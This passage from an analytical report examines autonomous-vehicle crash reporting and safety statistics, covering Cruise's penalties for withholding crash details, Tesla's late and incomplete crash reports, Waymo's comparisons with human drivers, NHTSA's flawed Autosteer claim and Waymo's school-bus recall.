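Cruise's disclosures led to three financial penalties. The smallest came from the CPUC, which had accused the company of withholding information and making misleading public comments. Cruise offered $75,000 but eventually paid $112,500, the maximum of $7,500 a day for the 15 days it withheld the full details (Claims Journal, 2024). The commission declined the city transport agency's request for an independent investigation and relied on the law firm's report (SFist, *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian Dragging Incident*, 2024). Cruise also paid the injured woman $8 million in a settlement.

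In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. NHTSA's *Consent Order* doesn't explain how the agency reached that sum, but the maximum daily penalty would produce about the same amount. Cruise left the first report uncorrected for 31 days and the second for 23. At $27,874 a day, the limit in force in 2025, those 54 days come to about $1.5 million. A daily penalty is therefore modest when a company hides a single crash for a month, even if someone was badly hurt.

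The agreement also required Cruise to report regularly to NHTSA on its software updates, its known traffic violations, and the number of cars and miles in each ZIP code. NHTSA has declined to require much of this information from the industry as a whole.

The last penalty, of $500,000, came in a criminal case. In November 2024 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced that Cruise had admitted giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Cruise paid under a deferred prosecution agreement, which lets prosecutors revive the charge if the company breaks the terms within three years.

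Ten months earlier, Quinn Emanuel had concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude. The firm's clients were Cruise and GM. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm's report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions.

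The most likely explanation is that nobody at Cruise organized a cover-up, but people who knew about the dragging were content not to mention it when nobody asked. Cruise sent NHTSA the video within hours and played it repeatedly for city officials, which it would not have done if it had wanted to hide the dragging from everyone. But several employees recalled colleagues expressing relief that the DMV hadn't noticed, and one had heard of a remark that "we dodged a bullet". The company's admission settles its legal responsibility but doesn't show what each employee intended.

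### How Tesla learns of a crash

Tesla's Level 2 systems, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD), run in cars owned by the public. Unlike Cruise, Tesla has no employees who arrive at the scene of a crash within minutes. It relies heavily on telemetry, the data its cars send back over the mobile network.

Tesla's cars usually report a crash by telemetry only if it sets off an explosive safety device, such as an air bag, a seat-belt tensioner or a mechanism in the hood that protects pedestrians. The antenna must also survive the impact, and the car must have a mobile signal. In *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), a summary of its investigation into Autopilot, NHTSA concluded that Tesla does not know of every crash involving the system, or even every severe one. Investigators found crashes with Autopilot engaged that telemetry had never reported to the company.

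Telemetry misses many milder crashes because no air bag deploys, and some of the most violent ones because the car can no longer transmit. It can also miss crashes on remote roads with no signal.

NHTSA calculated from national data for 2021 that air bags deploy in only 18 percent of the crashes that police record. That figure covers all makes of car, with or without driver assistance, and the order doesn't require a report of every minor Level 2 crash. Tesla also hears about crashes from owners, lawsuits and the press, so the figure doesn't show what share of its reportable crashes Tesla fails to report. But the order covers any crash that puts someone in hospital or in which a vehicle hits a pedestrian, even if no air bag deploys, and Tesla may depend on a person to tell it about such a crash.

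Most of the other Level 2 manufacturers that NHTSA questioned had less information about crashes than Tesla did, because they waited for customers to file claims before investigating. So Tesla may report a larger share of its crashes than its competitors do, and NHTSA did not base its findings on a simple comparison of report counts.

Despite the gaps, the agency was able to review 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use, including 510 it gathered through the order between August 2022 and August 2023. In 211 of the 956, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or other obstacle in its path. Investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of these, and in 59 an attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to see it. These findings contributed to the Autopilot recall of December 2023. Investigators can find a common fault from an incomplete set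 of reports if each report comes with good data, but they cannot work out how often Autopilot crashes, and they could miss a rare fault if every case of it is missing from the set.

### Reports that arrived months late

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit, AQ25002, of Tesla's compliance with the order. The agency had found many crash reports that Tesla submitted "several months or more" after the crash. The order then generally required reports within one or five days of the company learning of a crash. Claims Journal reported that Tesla attributed the delays to a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

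Two months later the agency sent Tesla a list of more than 100 potentially late reports and a set of detailed questions. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) points to several possible failures in the flow of information. Communication modules in some cars may have malfunctioned. NHTSA asked about outages in the telemetry feed and in the software that searches Tesla's databases. It also understood that some data sources had not been identifying crashes as intended, and that Tesla had gone back through the "older data" to find the crashes it had missed.

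The first question was when Tesla received notice of each crash, because the order's deadline runs from that date. If a car's module failed and Tesla heard nothing about the crash for six months, a report filed promptly afterwards may have been on time. If the data reached Tesla's computers but no program flagged it, the same delay might be a violation, because the order counts any information from any source as notice.

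Anyone can identify a late report by comparing its date with the date of the crash, but a crash that a company never reports can't be detected this way. NHTSA found one possible example in a newspaper story about a crash that killed four people, which Tesla reportedly blamed on a drunk driver. The agency asked why Tesla had not reported the crash under the order and whether any of the company's data still awaited review.

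NHTSA gave Tesla until 21 November 2025 to reply. The letter made no finding that Tesla had broken the order.

### Crashes in glare and dust

A separate investigation shows how a late report can delay a repair. Since 2021 Tesla has been moving its cars from cameras and radar to cameras alone. Sun glare or airborne dust can blind a camera, so Tesla added software meant to detect when the view has deteriorated and warn the driver. Four reports filed under the order described FSD crashes in poor visibility and led NHTSA to open investigation PE24031 in October 2024, covering about 2.4 million vehicles.

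By March 2026 NHTSA had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal. In those it had reviewed, FSD gave no warning or gave one only just before impact. The agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, the more intensive stage that can precede a recall.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024, 212 days later, and began developing an update to the warning software the next day, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The agency doesn't state that the report prompted the update, but the timing suggests the two may be connected. If Tesla began work because it had finally examined the crash, the fix was also delayed by about seven months, while FSD remained in use.

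The fix may also be partial. Tesla's own analysis found that the new software might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. When NHTSA wrote its summary, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which vehicles had it, so it couldn't compare crashes before and after the change.

The count of nine is probably too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged. The agency thought this could have led to underreporting for part of the period. A crash might be on record, but a search for FSD crashes will miss it if nobody labelled it as one. NHTSA also found more crashes in similar conditions in Tesla's answers.

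Even so, NHTSA might not have opened this investigation without the order. The agency's tally lists the order or the press as the source for seven of the nine crashes and the manufacturer as the source for two. None came from owners' complaints or from early-warning reports of deaths and injuries, the channels that the carmakers' alliance said would be enough if the order no longer covered Level 2 systems.

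### Blacked-out narratives

Tesla withholds its crash narratives from the public as confidential business information. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal complained that Tesla is the only company that regularly does this for crashes involving its driver assistance. They based that comparison on work by the safety researcher Philip Koopman (Senator Markey's office, 2026).

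The senators inferred that NHTSA has the power to reject Tesla's confidentiality claims but doesn't use it. That may be right, but the text Tesla claims is confidential stays secret until the agency's chief counsel rules, so a slow decision keeps it from the public just as an approval would.

In the low-visibility case, an outsider who could read the narratives might have noticed several crashes in glare and dust without waiting for the agency to group them. But a published narrative can still be incomplete. Cruise's first report did not mention the dragging, so readers would not have learned of it even from the full text.

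Markey and Blumenthal also criticized Tesla's published safety statistics and the limits of its telemetry. They wanted NHTSA to collect mileage, fleet sizes and reports of dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a crash. Their letter cites a Reuters investigation in which former Tesla employees who had labelled video from the cars described footage of cars nearly hitting children and of one passing a stopped school bus. The order did not require Tesla to report these incidents. The senators asked for answers by 6 July 2026.

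### Which of these failures penalties can cure

Penalties work best against concealment, because the prospect of punishment can change an employee's decision to leave out a known fact. The power to stop a fleet is a stronger deterrent than a daily fine. Cruise's three penalties came to about $2.1 million, roughly a quarter of its settlement with the injured woman. Losing its permits hurt the company far more. It had to halt its driverless service in California, and in December 2023 it announced that it was cutting 24 percent of its staff. Eleven employees who had some part in the briefings had left by the time of the law firm's report.

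But someone must first discover the omission. Cruise's came out quickly because NHTSA had asked for the video and officials at different agencies talked to each other. If Cruise had sent only its written report, the agency would have had little reason to suspect anything was missing. Requiring video with every report of a serious robotaxi crash would make concealment riskier even if the fines stayed the same.

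Fines have a less predictable effect on faulty data collection. The threat of a fine gives a company reason to maintain its databases, test its alerts and hire people to check them, but it can also discourage the company from looking for old mistakes. Tesla faced questions about late reports partly because it searched its older data, and it would have had fewer late reports to explain if it had never searched. NHTSA's settlement with Cruise shows one way to reduce this problem. Cruise reviewed all its past reports and corrected four others, which concerned low-speed crashes without severe injuries. In return, NHTSA released it from further civil penalties over the reports it had already filed. Offering similar terms to any company for a limited time would probably get more missing crashes reported than threatening a penalty for each one.

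NHTSA can't use penalties to fix structural blindness under the present rules, because a company that never hears of a crash has no duty to report it, and the order doesn't cover near misses. NHTSA would have to change the duty, for instance by requiring companies to detect crashes when their cars are technically able to, as Consumer Reports proposed. It could then fine companies that didn't comply.

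The line between collecting data badly and being unable to detect a crash depends on how the company built its system. Tesla chose which events make its cars send data, and it could choose others, but the order gives it no legal reason to.

NHTSA could estimate how many reportable crashes it is missing without waiting for better telemetry. It could take every police-recorded crash of a Tesla in a few counties, use the data stored in each car to determine whether Autopilot or FSD had been on, and count how many of the reportable crashes had been reported to the agency. The sample would still miss crashes that police never recorded and cars whose data did not survive.

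## Comparing a fleet's crash rate with human driving: Waymo and Tesla

The crash-reporting order doesn't require companies to disclose their mileage, but Waymo publishes its own. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers on a web page called the Safety Impact hub. The latest version published in a peer-reviewed journal covers the first 56.7 million of those miles, up to January 2025.

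### How Waymo builds the comparison

That journal article is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo. They took Waymo's crashes from its reports under the crash-reporting order. For human drivers, they used police records of passenger-vehicle crashes in the same areas and state estimates of how far people drove there. They left out freeways, where Waymo had driven very little. They also gave more weight to the neighborhoods where Waymo drives most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile.

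A robotaxi fleet's crash rate counts the fleet's crashed vehicles, so the comparable human rate is crashed vehicles per mile rather than crashes per mile. When two human drivers collide, police record one crash but two crashed vehicles, while a robotaxi that collides with a human-driven car adds one vehicle to the robotaxi total. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet with the first number makes the fleet look almost twice as bad as it should.

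People also fail to report many crashes to the police, whereas Waymo has to report even minor injuries. NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported, so the Waymo team divided the human injury rate by 0.68, which raises it by almost half. They made no such adjustment for air bag deployments or serious injuries, which probably favors the human drivers slightly. Waymo concedes that a national estimate may not fit each city.

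At 56.7 million miles, Waymo's rate was significantly lower for all three outcomes. The largest gain was at intersections, with 96 percent fewer injury crashes (95 percent interval 87 to 99) and 91 percent fewer air bag crashes (76 to 98). The hub now applies the same method to almost five times the mileage:

| Outcome, through June 2026 | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
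|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79 to 85) |
| Air bag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77 to 85) |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85 to 99) |

The counts follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals come from a Poisson calculation on those counts. This calculation treats the human benchmark as exact, so the intervals account for chance variation but not for errors in the benchmark.

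Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the injury reduction would still be about 74 percent, down from 82. The serious-injury result is less certain because it is based on only three crashes. Waymo counts a crash in this category only after obtaining a police report that confirms the severity, and marks the case "unknown" if it can't get one. Two more serious-injury crashes would lower the reduction from 95 to 91 percent.

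Results for single cities can mislead. The hub shows 100 percent fewer serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. A fleet just as safe as human drivers would have had none by chance about 15 percent of the time.

### A separate count by the insurers' institute

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, accounted for unreported crashes by removing Waymo's trivial crashes instead of adjusting the human figures. The researchers read the narratives of 736 crashes involving highly automated vehicles from several companies and judged that a reasonable person would definitely or possibly have reported 22 percent of them to the police. Of those crashes, 64 involved a driverless Waymo, over about 50 million miles between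 2021 and 2024.

Waymo's crash rate was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers (interval 60 to 75), and its rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower. Its cars hit another vehicle from behind 91 percent less often and were hit from behind 40 percent less often, though the 40 percent difference could be due to chance.

The judgments are subjective, but Teoh and Kidd checked them against police involvement, which the reports mentioned in 68 percent of the crashes the two researchers had classed as reportable and 16 percent of the others. The institute isn't completely independent of Waymo, since Teoh and Kidd had written a checklist for such studies with several Waymo researchers, but they classified the crashes themselves. Waymo welcomed the result as confirmation of its own analyses, according to Streetsblog USA's *Report: Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026).

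The two studies differ most on San Francisco. IIHS found that Waymo's cars had only 35 percent fewer crashes of all kinds than human drivers, and 76 percent fewer injury crashes, while Waymo's hub shows 90 percent fewer injury crashes. Much of the gap comes from the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury-crash involvements per million miles, and IIHS uses 1.27. The adjustment for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5 in that difference. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, because Waymo weights its benchmark towards the busy streets its cars use, while IIHS averages over an urban area that includes Oakland and other nearby places. Both choices are defensible, and Waymo had far fewer injury crashes under either, but anyone quoting an exact percentage should say which benchmark it uses.

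Another objection, made in Streetsblog's headline, is that the average human driver is a low standard. The average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues answer that it is legitimate to compare robotaxis either with how people actually drive or with how well they could drive. Only the first comparison is practical at present, because nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive.

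### What 271 million miles show about deaths

The US death rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive between 214 and 273 million miles without a death to show that its rate was lower. RAND's *Driving to Safety* arrived at 275 million miles in 2016, using a rate of 1.09. That seemed impractical at the time, since a test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would have needed about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

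Waymo has now driven that far. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that it had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, so it added about 100 million in the next six months. At that pace, it passed 275 million in early July 2026.

But the rule of three applies only when there have been no fatal crashes, and Waymo's cars have been in some. In January 2025 a speeding car ran into a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed a person. In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo and died after another car struck the rider. In August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, as CBS News reported in *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Someone other than Waymo appears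 to have started each of these crashes. Waymo's method would still count them, because the human benchmark also includes crashes in which the driver was not at fault.

The national death rate is also a poor match for Waymo's record because it is based on the number of people killed on all roads, including freeways, whereas Waymo counts its vehicles in crashes on surface streets. In the IIHS data, which are a closer match, human drivers in the study areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion non-freeway miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles.

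Waymo had two fatal crashes before July 2026, if those in San Francisco and Tempe were the only ones. Average human driving would produce two or fewer about 6 percent of the time, so the record is encouraging but could still be luck. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths, and it reports deaths together with serious injuries.

Estimating a death rate precisely would take far longer. RAND calculated that a fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles before its rate could be estimated to within 20 percent, because an estimate that precise requires about 96 deaths. Driving that far would take Waymo more than 40 years at its pace in early 2026, although its fleet is growing.

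Simulation offers some evidence in the meantime. Waymo reconstructed fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This supports the view that robotaxis will prevent many deaths that human drivers now cause. But the simulations can't reveal ways that only a robotaxi might kill someone, because the reconstructed crashes all began with human drivers.

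### Do miles on older software count?

Waymo has replaced its software many times since its first driverless mile, and the hub pools the miles from all the versions. The company argues that splitting the miles by version would weaken the statistics, and that researchers studying automatic emergency braking also pool different versions, and even different manufacturers. Most of the miles are also recent. Waymo drove almost 80 percent of them after January 2025, and 37 percent in the first half of 2026 alone.

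Miles driven on earlier releases are good evidence about a new release if it is at least as safe as they were. That is usually a reasonable assumption, since the injury crash rate has stayed well below the human rate as the fleet has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that an early Waymo study found 80 percent fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. The current figure is 82 percent. But an update can introduce a fault that can't be detected in data from before the update.

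Suppose a software release stays in service for two months while the fleet drives 17 million miles a month. Over those 34 million miles, human drivers would average about 128 injury crashes, seven crashes with a serious injury or death, and less than one fatal crash. We could soon tell from the release's record whether it causes more injuries than people do. We could make only a rough comparison for serious injuries and almost none for deaths, since even average human drivers would have a 47 percent chance of no fatal crash over that distance.

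So for the rarest harms, confidence in the current release has to come from the record of older software or from tests before release. Waymo relies on both. It assesses every new version against acceptance criteria before deployment, and later uses the crash record to check whether that process works.

### Easier roads, newer cars and human backup

The clearest selection effect in the driving data is the omission of freeways. Neither comparison includes them, although they accounted for 22 percent of human drivers' police-reported crash involvements in the areas IIHS studied. Miller (2026) reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that the failures behind Waymo's June 2026 recall included driving past ramp closures. A crash rate for surface streets does not show how the cars handle freeways or closed ramps.

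Waymo's cars also seem to spend much more time on slow streets. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS comparison happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 percent of the human drivers' crashes. Slower impacts cause fewer serious injuries. Waymo's weighting by neighborhood corrects for some of this, but it doesn't match Waymo and human driving by speed limit or time of day, because the human mileage data aren't detailed enough.

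Waymo says its cities get no appreciable snow, so the comparison is fair for those cities but can't show how the cars would perform in a northern winter.

Newer cars have fewer and milder crashes whoever drives them, so comparing a new self-driving fleet with the whole national fleet mixes the effect of the software with that of better brakes, sensors and crumple zones. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re measured this using liability insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall, and 86 and 90 percent fewer than recent models driven by people. These figures imply that people in newer cars had roughly 15 to 20 percent fewer claims than drivers in general. A difference of that size hardly matters when the reduction is about 90 percent, but it could account for all of a 15 percent advantage.

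Robotaxis also have fewer people inside to injure. Of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS comparison, 31 were empty, and 25 of those had crashes that damaged only property. Waymo replies that its air bags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off an air bag have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. This suggests that empty seats explain only a small part of the result.

Human supervision can hide software failures, because a test driver who brakes in time prevents a crash that would have counted against the software. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that automated cars with a safety driver in San Francisco crashed at about the same rate as human drivers. That rate reflects the person and the computer together, and the computer might do better or worse alone. For *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020),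 which covered 6.1 million miles of supervised driving, Waymo simulated what would have happened if the test driver had not taken over, and counted the simulated collisions alongside the real ones. The driverless miles on the hub don't have this problem, although remote staff can still advise the car.

Most comparisons can't be made because the mileage is missing. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because the other companies publish little or no mileage data. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) tried to estimate how far all US automated vehicles had driven by the end of 2025 by scaling up Waymo's total. Two estimates of Waymo's share of the miles, 49 and 68 percent, imply totals of about 350 million and 250 million miles. The study used the average share and got roughly 300 million, but any crash rate based on that total is uncertain too.

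A mismatched denominator is harder to spot. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divided incidents from several jurisdictions by miles driven only in California and got 1.67 per million miles. That looks close to the human figure of 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, but the study urges caution. The incidents include near misses, and the human figure counts each crash once, however many vehicles were involved.

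Researchers can compare the mix of crashes without mileage data, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* does. If intersection crashes make up a smaller share of a fleet's crashes than of human drivers' crashes, the fleet is relatively good at intersections. But doubling the fleet's crashes of every type would leave the mix unchanged, so this method can't show whether the fleet is safer than human drivers overall.

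### NHTSA's 40 percent claim for Autosteer

Missing mileage data once led NHTSA to a badly founded conclusion. After a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, the agency investigated Tesla's Autopilot, and in January 2017 it announced that the crash rate of Tesla vehicles "dropped by almost 40 percent after Autosteer installation". Autosteer is the part of Autopilot that keeps the car in its lane. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, repeated the claim on Twitter the same day, and news organizations reported it widely.

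NHTSA published no crash counts or mileage with the claim. Quality Control Systems Corp., a small research firm, requested the data under the Freedom of Information Act in February 2017 and sued in June when it still had no decision. The agency then refused, saying disclosure would probably cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". After a court ruled against NHTSA, the government released the data in November 2018, 677 days after the announcement. The firm described its findings in *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019).

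NHTSA counted 86 air bag crashes in 64.8 million miles before Autosteer was installed and 192 in 235.9 million miles after. The rate fell 39 percent, from 1.33 crashes per million miles to 0.81. NHTSA calculated these rates correctly, but from incomplete mileage. For most of the cars that had been driven before they received Autosteer, Tesla had not supplied the exact odometer reading at installation. NHTSA left out the miles when it could not tell whether they came before or after installation, but still counted the crashes.

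The 43,781 cars fall almost entirely into four groups:

| Mileage data for the cars | Cars | Crashes and miles before | Crashes and miles after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reading at installation | 5,714 | 32 in 42.0 million | 64 in 52.8 million |
| Installation somewhere between two readings | 8,881 | 36 in 22.7 million | 45 in 63.2 million |
| Only a reading from after installation | 14,260 | 15 in 0 | 46 in 78.4 million |
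| No reading; NHTSA assumed Autosteer came with the car | 14,791 | 3 in 0 | 32 in 41.5 million |

The last two groups added 18 crashes but no miles to the "before" rate. This inflated the rate before Autosteer and made the later rate look better by comparison.

Cars in the second group drove about 58 million miles between the two readings, and NHTSA counted none of them. The crash rate rose by about 60 percent after installation if every car got Autosteer at the end of that interval, but fell by more than 75 percent if every car got it at the start. The actual change is somewhere between those figures, and the data aren't enough to narrow the range.

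Only the first group has complete mileage, and its crash rate rose by 59 percent, from 0.76 to 1.21 crashes per million miles. This doesn't prove that Autosteer made the cars more dangerous. The group contains just 13 percent of the cars, and allowing for chance alone, the increase could be anywhere from about 4 to 143 percent. Quality Control Systems also had doubts about the data, because in its statistical model, cars driven further were oddly less likely to crash. A car wrecked before Autosteer became available could also never enter the "before" group, which would make the earlier rate look lower than it was.

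NHTSA's comparison had other weaknesses. It covered all driving after installation, including miles with Autosteer switched off. Tesla had also added automatic emergency braking and other safety features during the earlier period, and these could have reduced crashes by themselves. The agency could have checked this by tracking the same models without Autopilot, but it asked Tesla only about cars that had it.

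By May 2018 NHTSA was calling its own assessment "cursory". The Highway Loss Data Institute, an affiliate of IIHS, separately analyzed insurance data and found that cars with Autopilot enabled had 13 percent fewer collision claims but no significant change in injury or property damage liability claims. These results weakly support a modest benefit, but not one of 40 percent.

### Tesla's current figures

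Tesla now makes larger claims for FSD. Its chief financial officer reportedly called a car using the system "10x safer" than one driven by a human, and Musk displayed a chart claiming 85 percent fewer crashes. The June 2026 letter from Senator Markey's office, which draws on the Reuters investigation and Philip Koopman's work, describes several ways the comparison favors Tesla.

According to the letter, Tesla counted crashes in its own cars that set off an air bag, but compared them with national data on crashes that left a vehicle needing a tow. Tow-away crashes are more common because a crash can disable a car without setting off an air bag. If human drivers had two tow-away crashes for every air bag crash, a fleet exactly as safe as the average driver would appear to have half as many crashes. Federal data on air bag crashes exist, so Tesla could have used the same measure for both groups.

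The second problem is that Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on at impact or during the preceding five seconds, while NHTSA's order uses a 30-second window. If FSD drifts towards a barrier and the driver takes control eight seconds before hitting it, the crash is in NHTSA's data but not in Tesla's FSD total. A short window has some justification, because a longer one includes some crashes that happened well after the software had stopped affecting the outcome. The carmakers' alliance also asked NHTSA for five seconds. Tesla could resolve the question by publishing its count for both windows.

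Tesla also compares its cars with the average vehicle on US roads, which is much older. Its telemetry misses some crashes, which lowers its count further. These problems make it impossible to judge the size of FSD's advantage over human driving from Tesla's numbers, but they don't show that FSD is more dangerous.

Even with perfect data, FSD's crash rate would measure the software and the supervising driver together. Drivers also choose when to switch FSD on, and may do so where driving is easy. A sound study would compare the same car models on the same kinds of road with FSD on and off, and would count driver interventions in dangerous situations as well as crashes. It could show whether supervised FSD is safer than driving unaided, but not whether the software could drive safely without supervision.

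### What a low average can hide

Waymo's evidence is much stronger than Tesla's. Its mileage, several benchmarks and the insurance claims all support the conclusion that its cars are in far fewer ordinary injury crashes than human drivers on the surface streets where they operate. But a fleet can be much safer on average and still have a dangerous fault that no human driver has.

A software fault that seriously injured someone once every 100 million miles would have caused about three serious crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles, which is the total on the hub. The fleet would still have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and the rate would not show whether the crashes came from a fault or from chance. Someone could find the fault only by reading the three reports and noticing a common cause.

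A crash rate does not measure dangerous behavior that has not yet caused a crash. Waymo's recall over cars that passed stopped school buses involved no reported collisions, according to The Machine Record, so those incidents did not change any figure on the hub.

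## Waymo robotaxis and stopped school buses

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly passed such buses in Austin and Atlanta, without hitting anyone. A software update had introduced a fault, and Waymo removed it from the whole fleet within eight weeks of the first known event. But its cars kept passing stopped school buses, and a year later NHTSA was investigating whether the repair had been adequate.

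### A fault that came with an update

Waymo programs its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. As a result, a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. It then drove on to clear the way, even though the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

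Earlier releases had the priority-vehicle feature but didn't cause this behavior. To catch the fault before release, testers would have had to notice that a new prediction method changed the effect of this existing feature. They couldn't have found the fault in the fleet's record of more than 100 million miles, a total it had passed in July 2025, because the release didn't exist yet.

Waymo rolled the release out gradually and had deployed it broadly by mid-September. A gradual rollout can let a company spot a common fault while few cars have it, but this fault was fairly rare. Waymo attributes 12 traffic citations to it, all between 25 September and 14 November, when the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. That is roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. At that rate, a tenth of the fleet running the new release would have produced one citation every six weeks on average.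 Waymo's own monitoring had a better chance of catching the fault than the citation rate suggests, because it could also detect events that led to no citation.

### Who noticed

On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring recorded one of its cars slowing to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and driving on before the stop arm had retracted. Nobody issued a ticket, but the company later identified the event as the first known case of the fault. In October, its engineers investigated why the fleet was passing stopped school buses more often and found the cause.

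Also on 22 September, a Waymo in Atlanta drove around the front of a school bus and down its far side while students were getting off. A phone video of it went viral. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the document that opened investigation PE25013 on 17 October, lists a media report as the only source. The crash-reporting order didn't require Waymo to report the incident, because there was no collision. NHTSA's investigators therefore had just one case, but they judged from the fleet's weekly mileage that earlier incidents were likely.

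Cameras on Austin's school buses had been recording violations by Waymo cars since the first week of classes in August, and the school district was mailing tickets to the company as the registered owner. But the bus drivers had not mentioned robotaxis to the district's police. The Atlanta incident led the district to review its footage, the police's assistant chief, Travis Pickford, said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district mailed more than 6,700 school-bus citations to all drivers that autumn, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, so a dozen addressed to one company were easy to overlook. On 29 October the district wrote to Waymo about 12 violations, asking it to fix the problem and pay $2,100 in fines.

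The cameras detected the events, which is the first step in reporting them, but for about two months nobody at the district suspected a common cause. A city whose school buses have no cameras may have no record of such events. For this reason, Koopman argued in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the known cases were probably a small part of the total.

### The fix and the request for a pause

On 30 October, a Waymo safety committee decided to release a software fix immediately instead of waiting for the next regular release. After validating the fix, the company installed it on every affected car between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritizes clearing the way for other vehicles over staying stopped for a school bus.

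Waymo responded quickly. It found the cause without waiting for an injury or a regulator's order, and it took 18 days from the decision to the last installation. Tesla took far longer just to report its fatal crash in poor visibility. Waymo had the advantage of owning all the cars and being able to see what each one had done. Still, the fleet drove about 16 million miles between the first known event and the completed fix. Waymo's recall report doesn't mention whether the company considered going back to the software from before 20 August. That would probably have removed the fault sooner, but it would also have undone any improvements in the update.

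In a letter dated 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), Austin ISD demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. The district had now counted 19 violations, including one in which a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Five occurred after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November that it had updated its software. The district concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended".

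Waymo refused to pause. Pickford said the company disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk. Waymo said the updates had meaningfully improved performance and that its cars had gone ahead cautiously when nobody was in their path.

The five violations were weaker evidence against the fix than the district thought. They all happened by 14 November, while Waymo was still installing the software, so the cars involved may not have had it. A violation on 1 December was stronger evidence, because every affected car had the fix by then. The district's police chief said the bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute when the Waymo passed it (FOX Business, *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*).

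In November Waymo could reasonably argue that it had found the cause and removed it. That argument was much harder to make after 1 December, but Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company still declined to suspend service when it announced a recall four days later. It had less disruptive options than giving up eight hours of service a day. Koopman suggested keeping the cars away from scheduled bus stops at pickup times, or having them treat every stopped school bus as if it were loading children.

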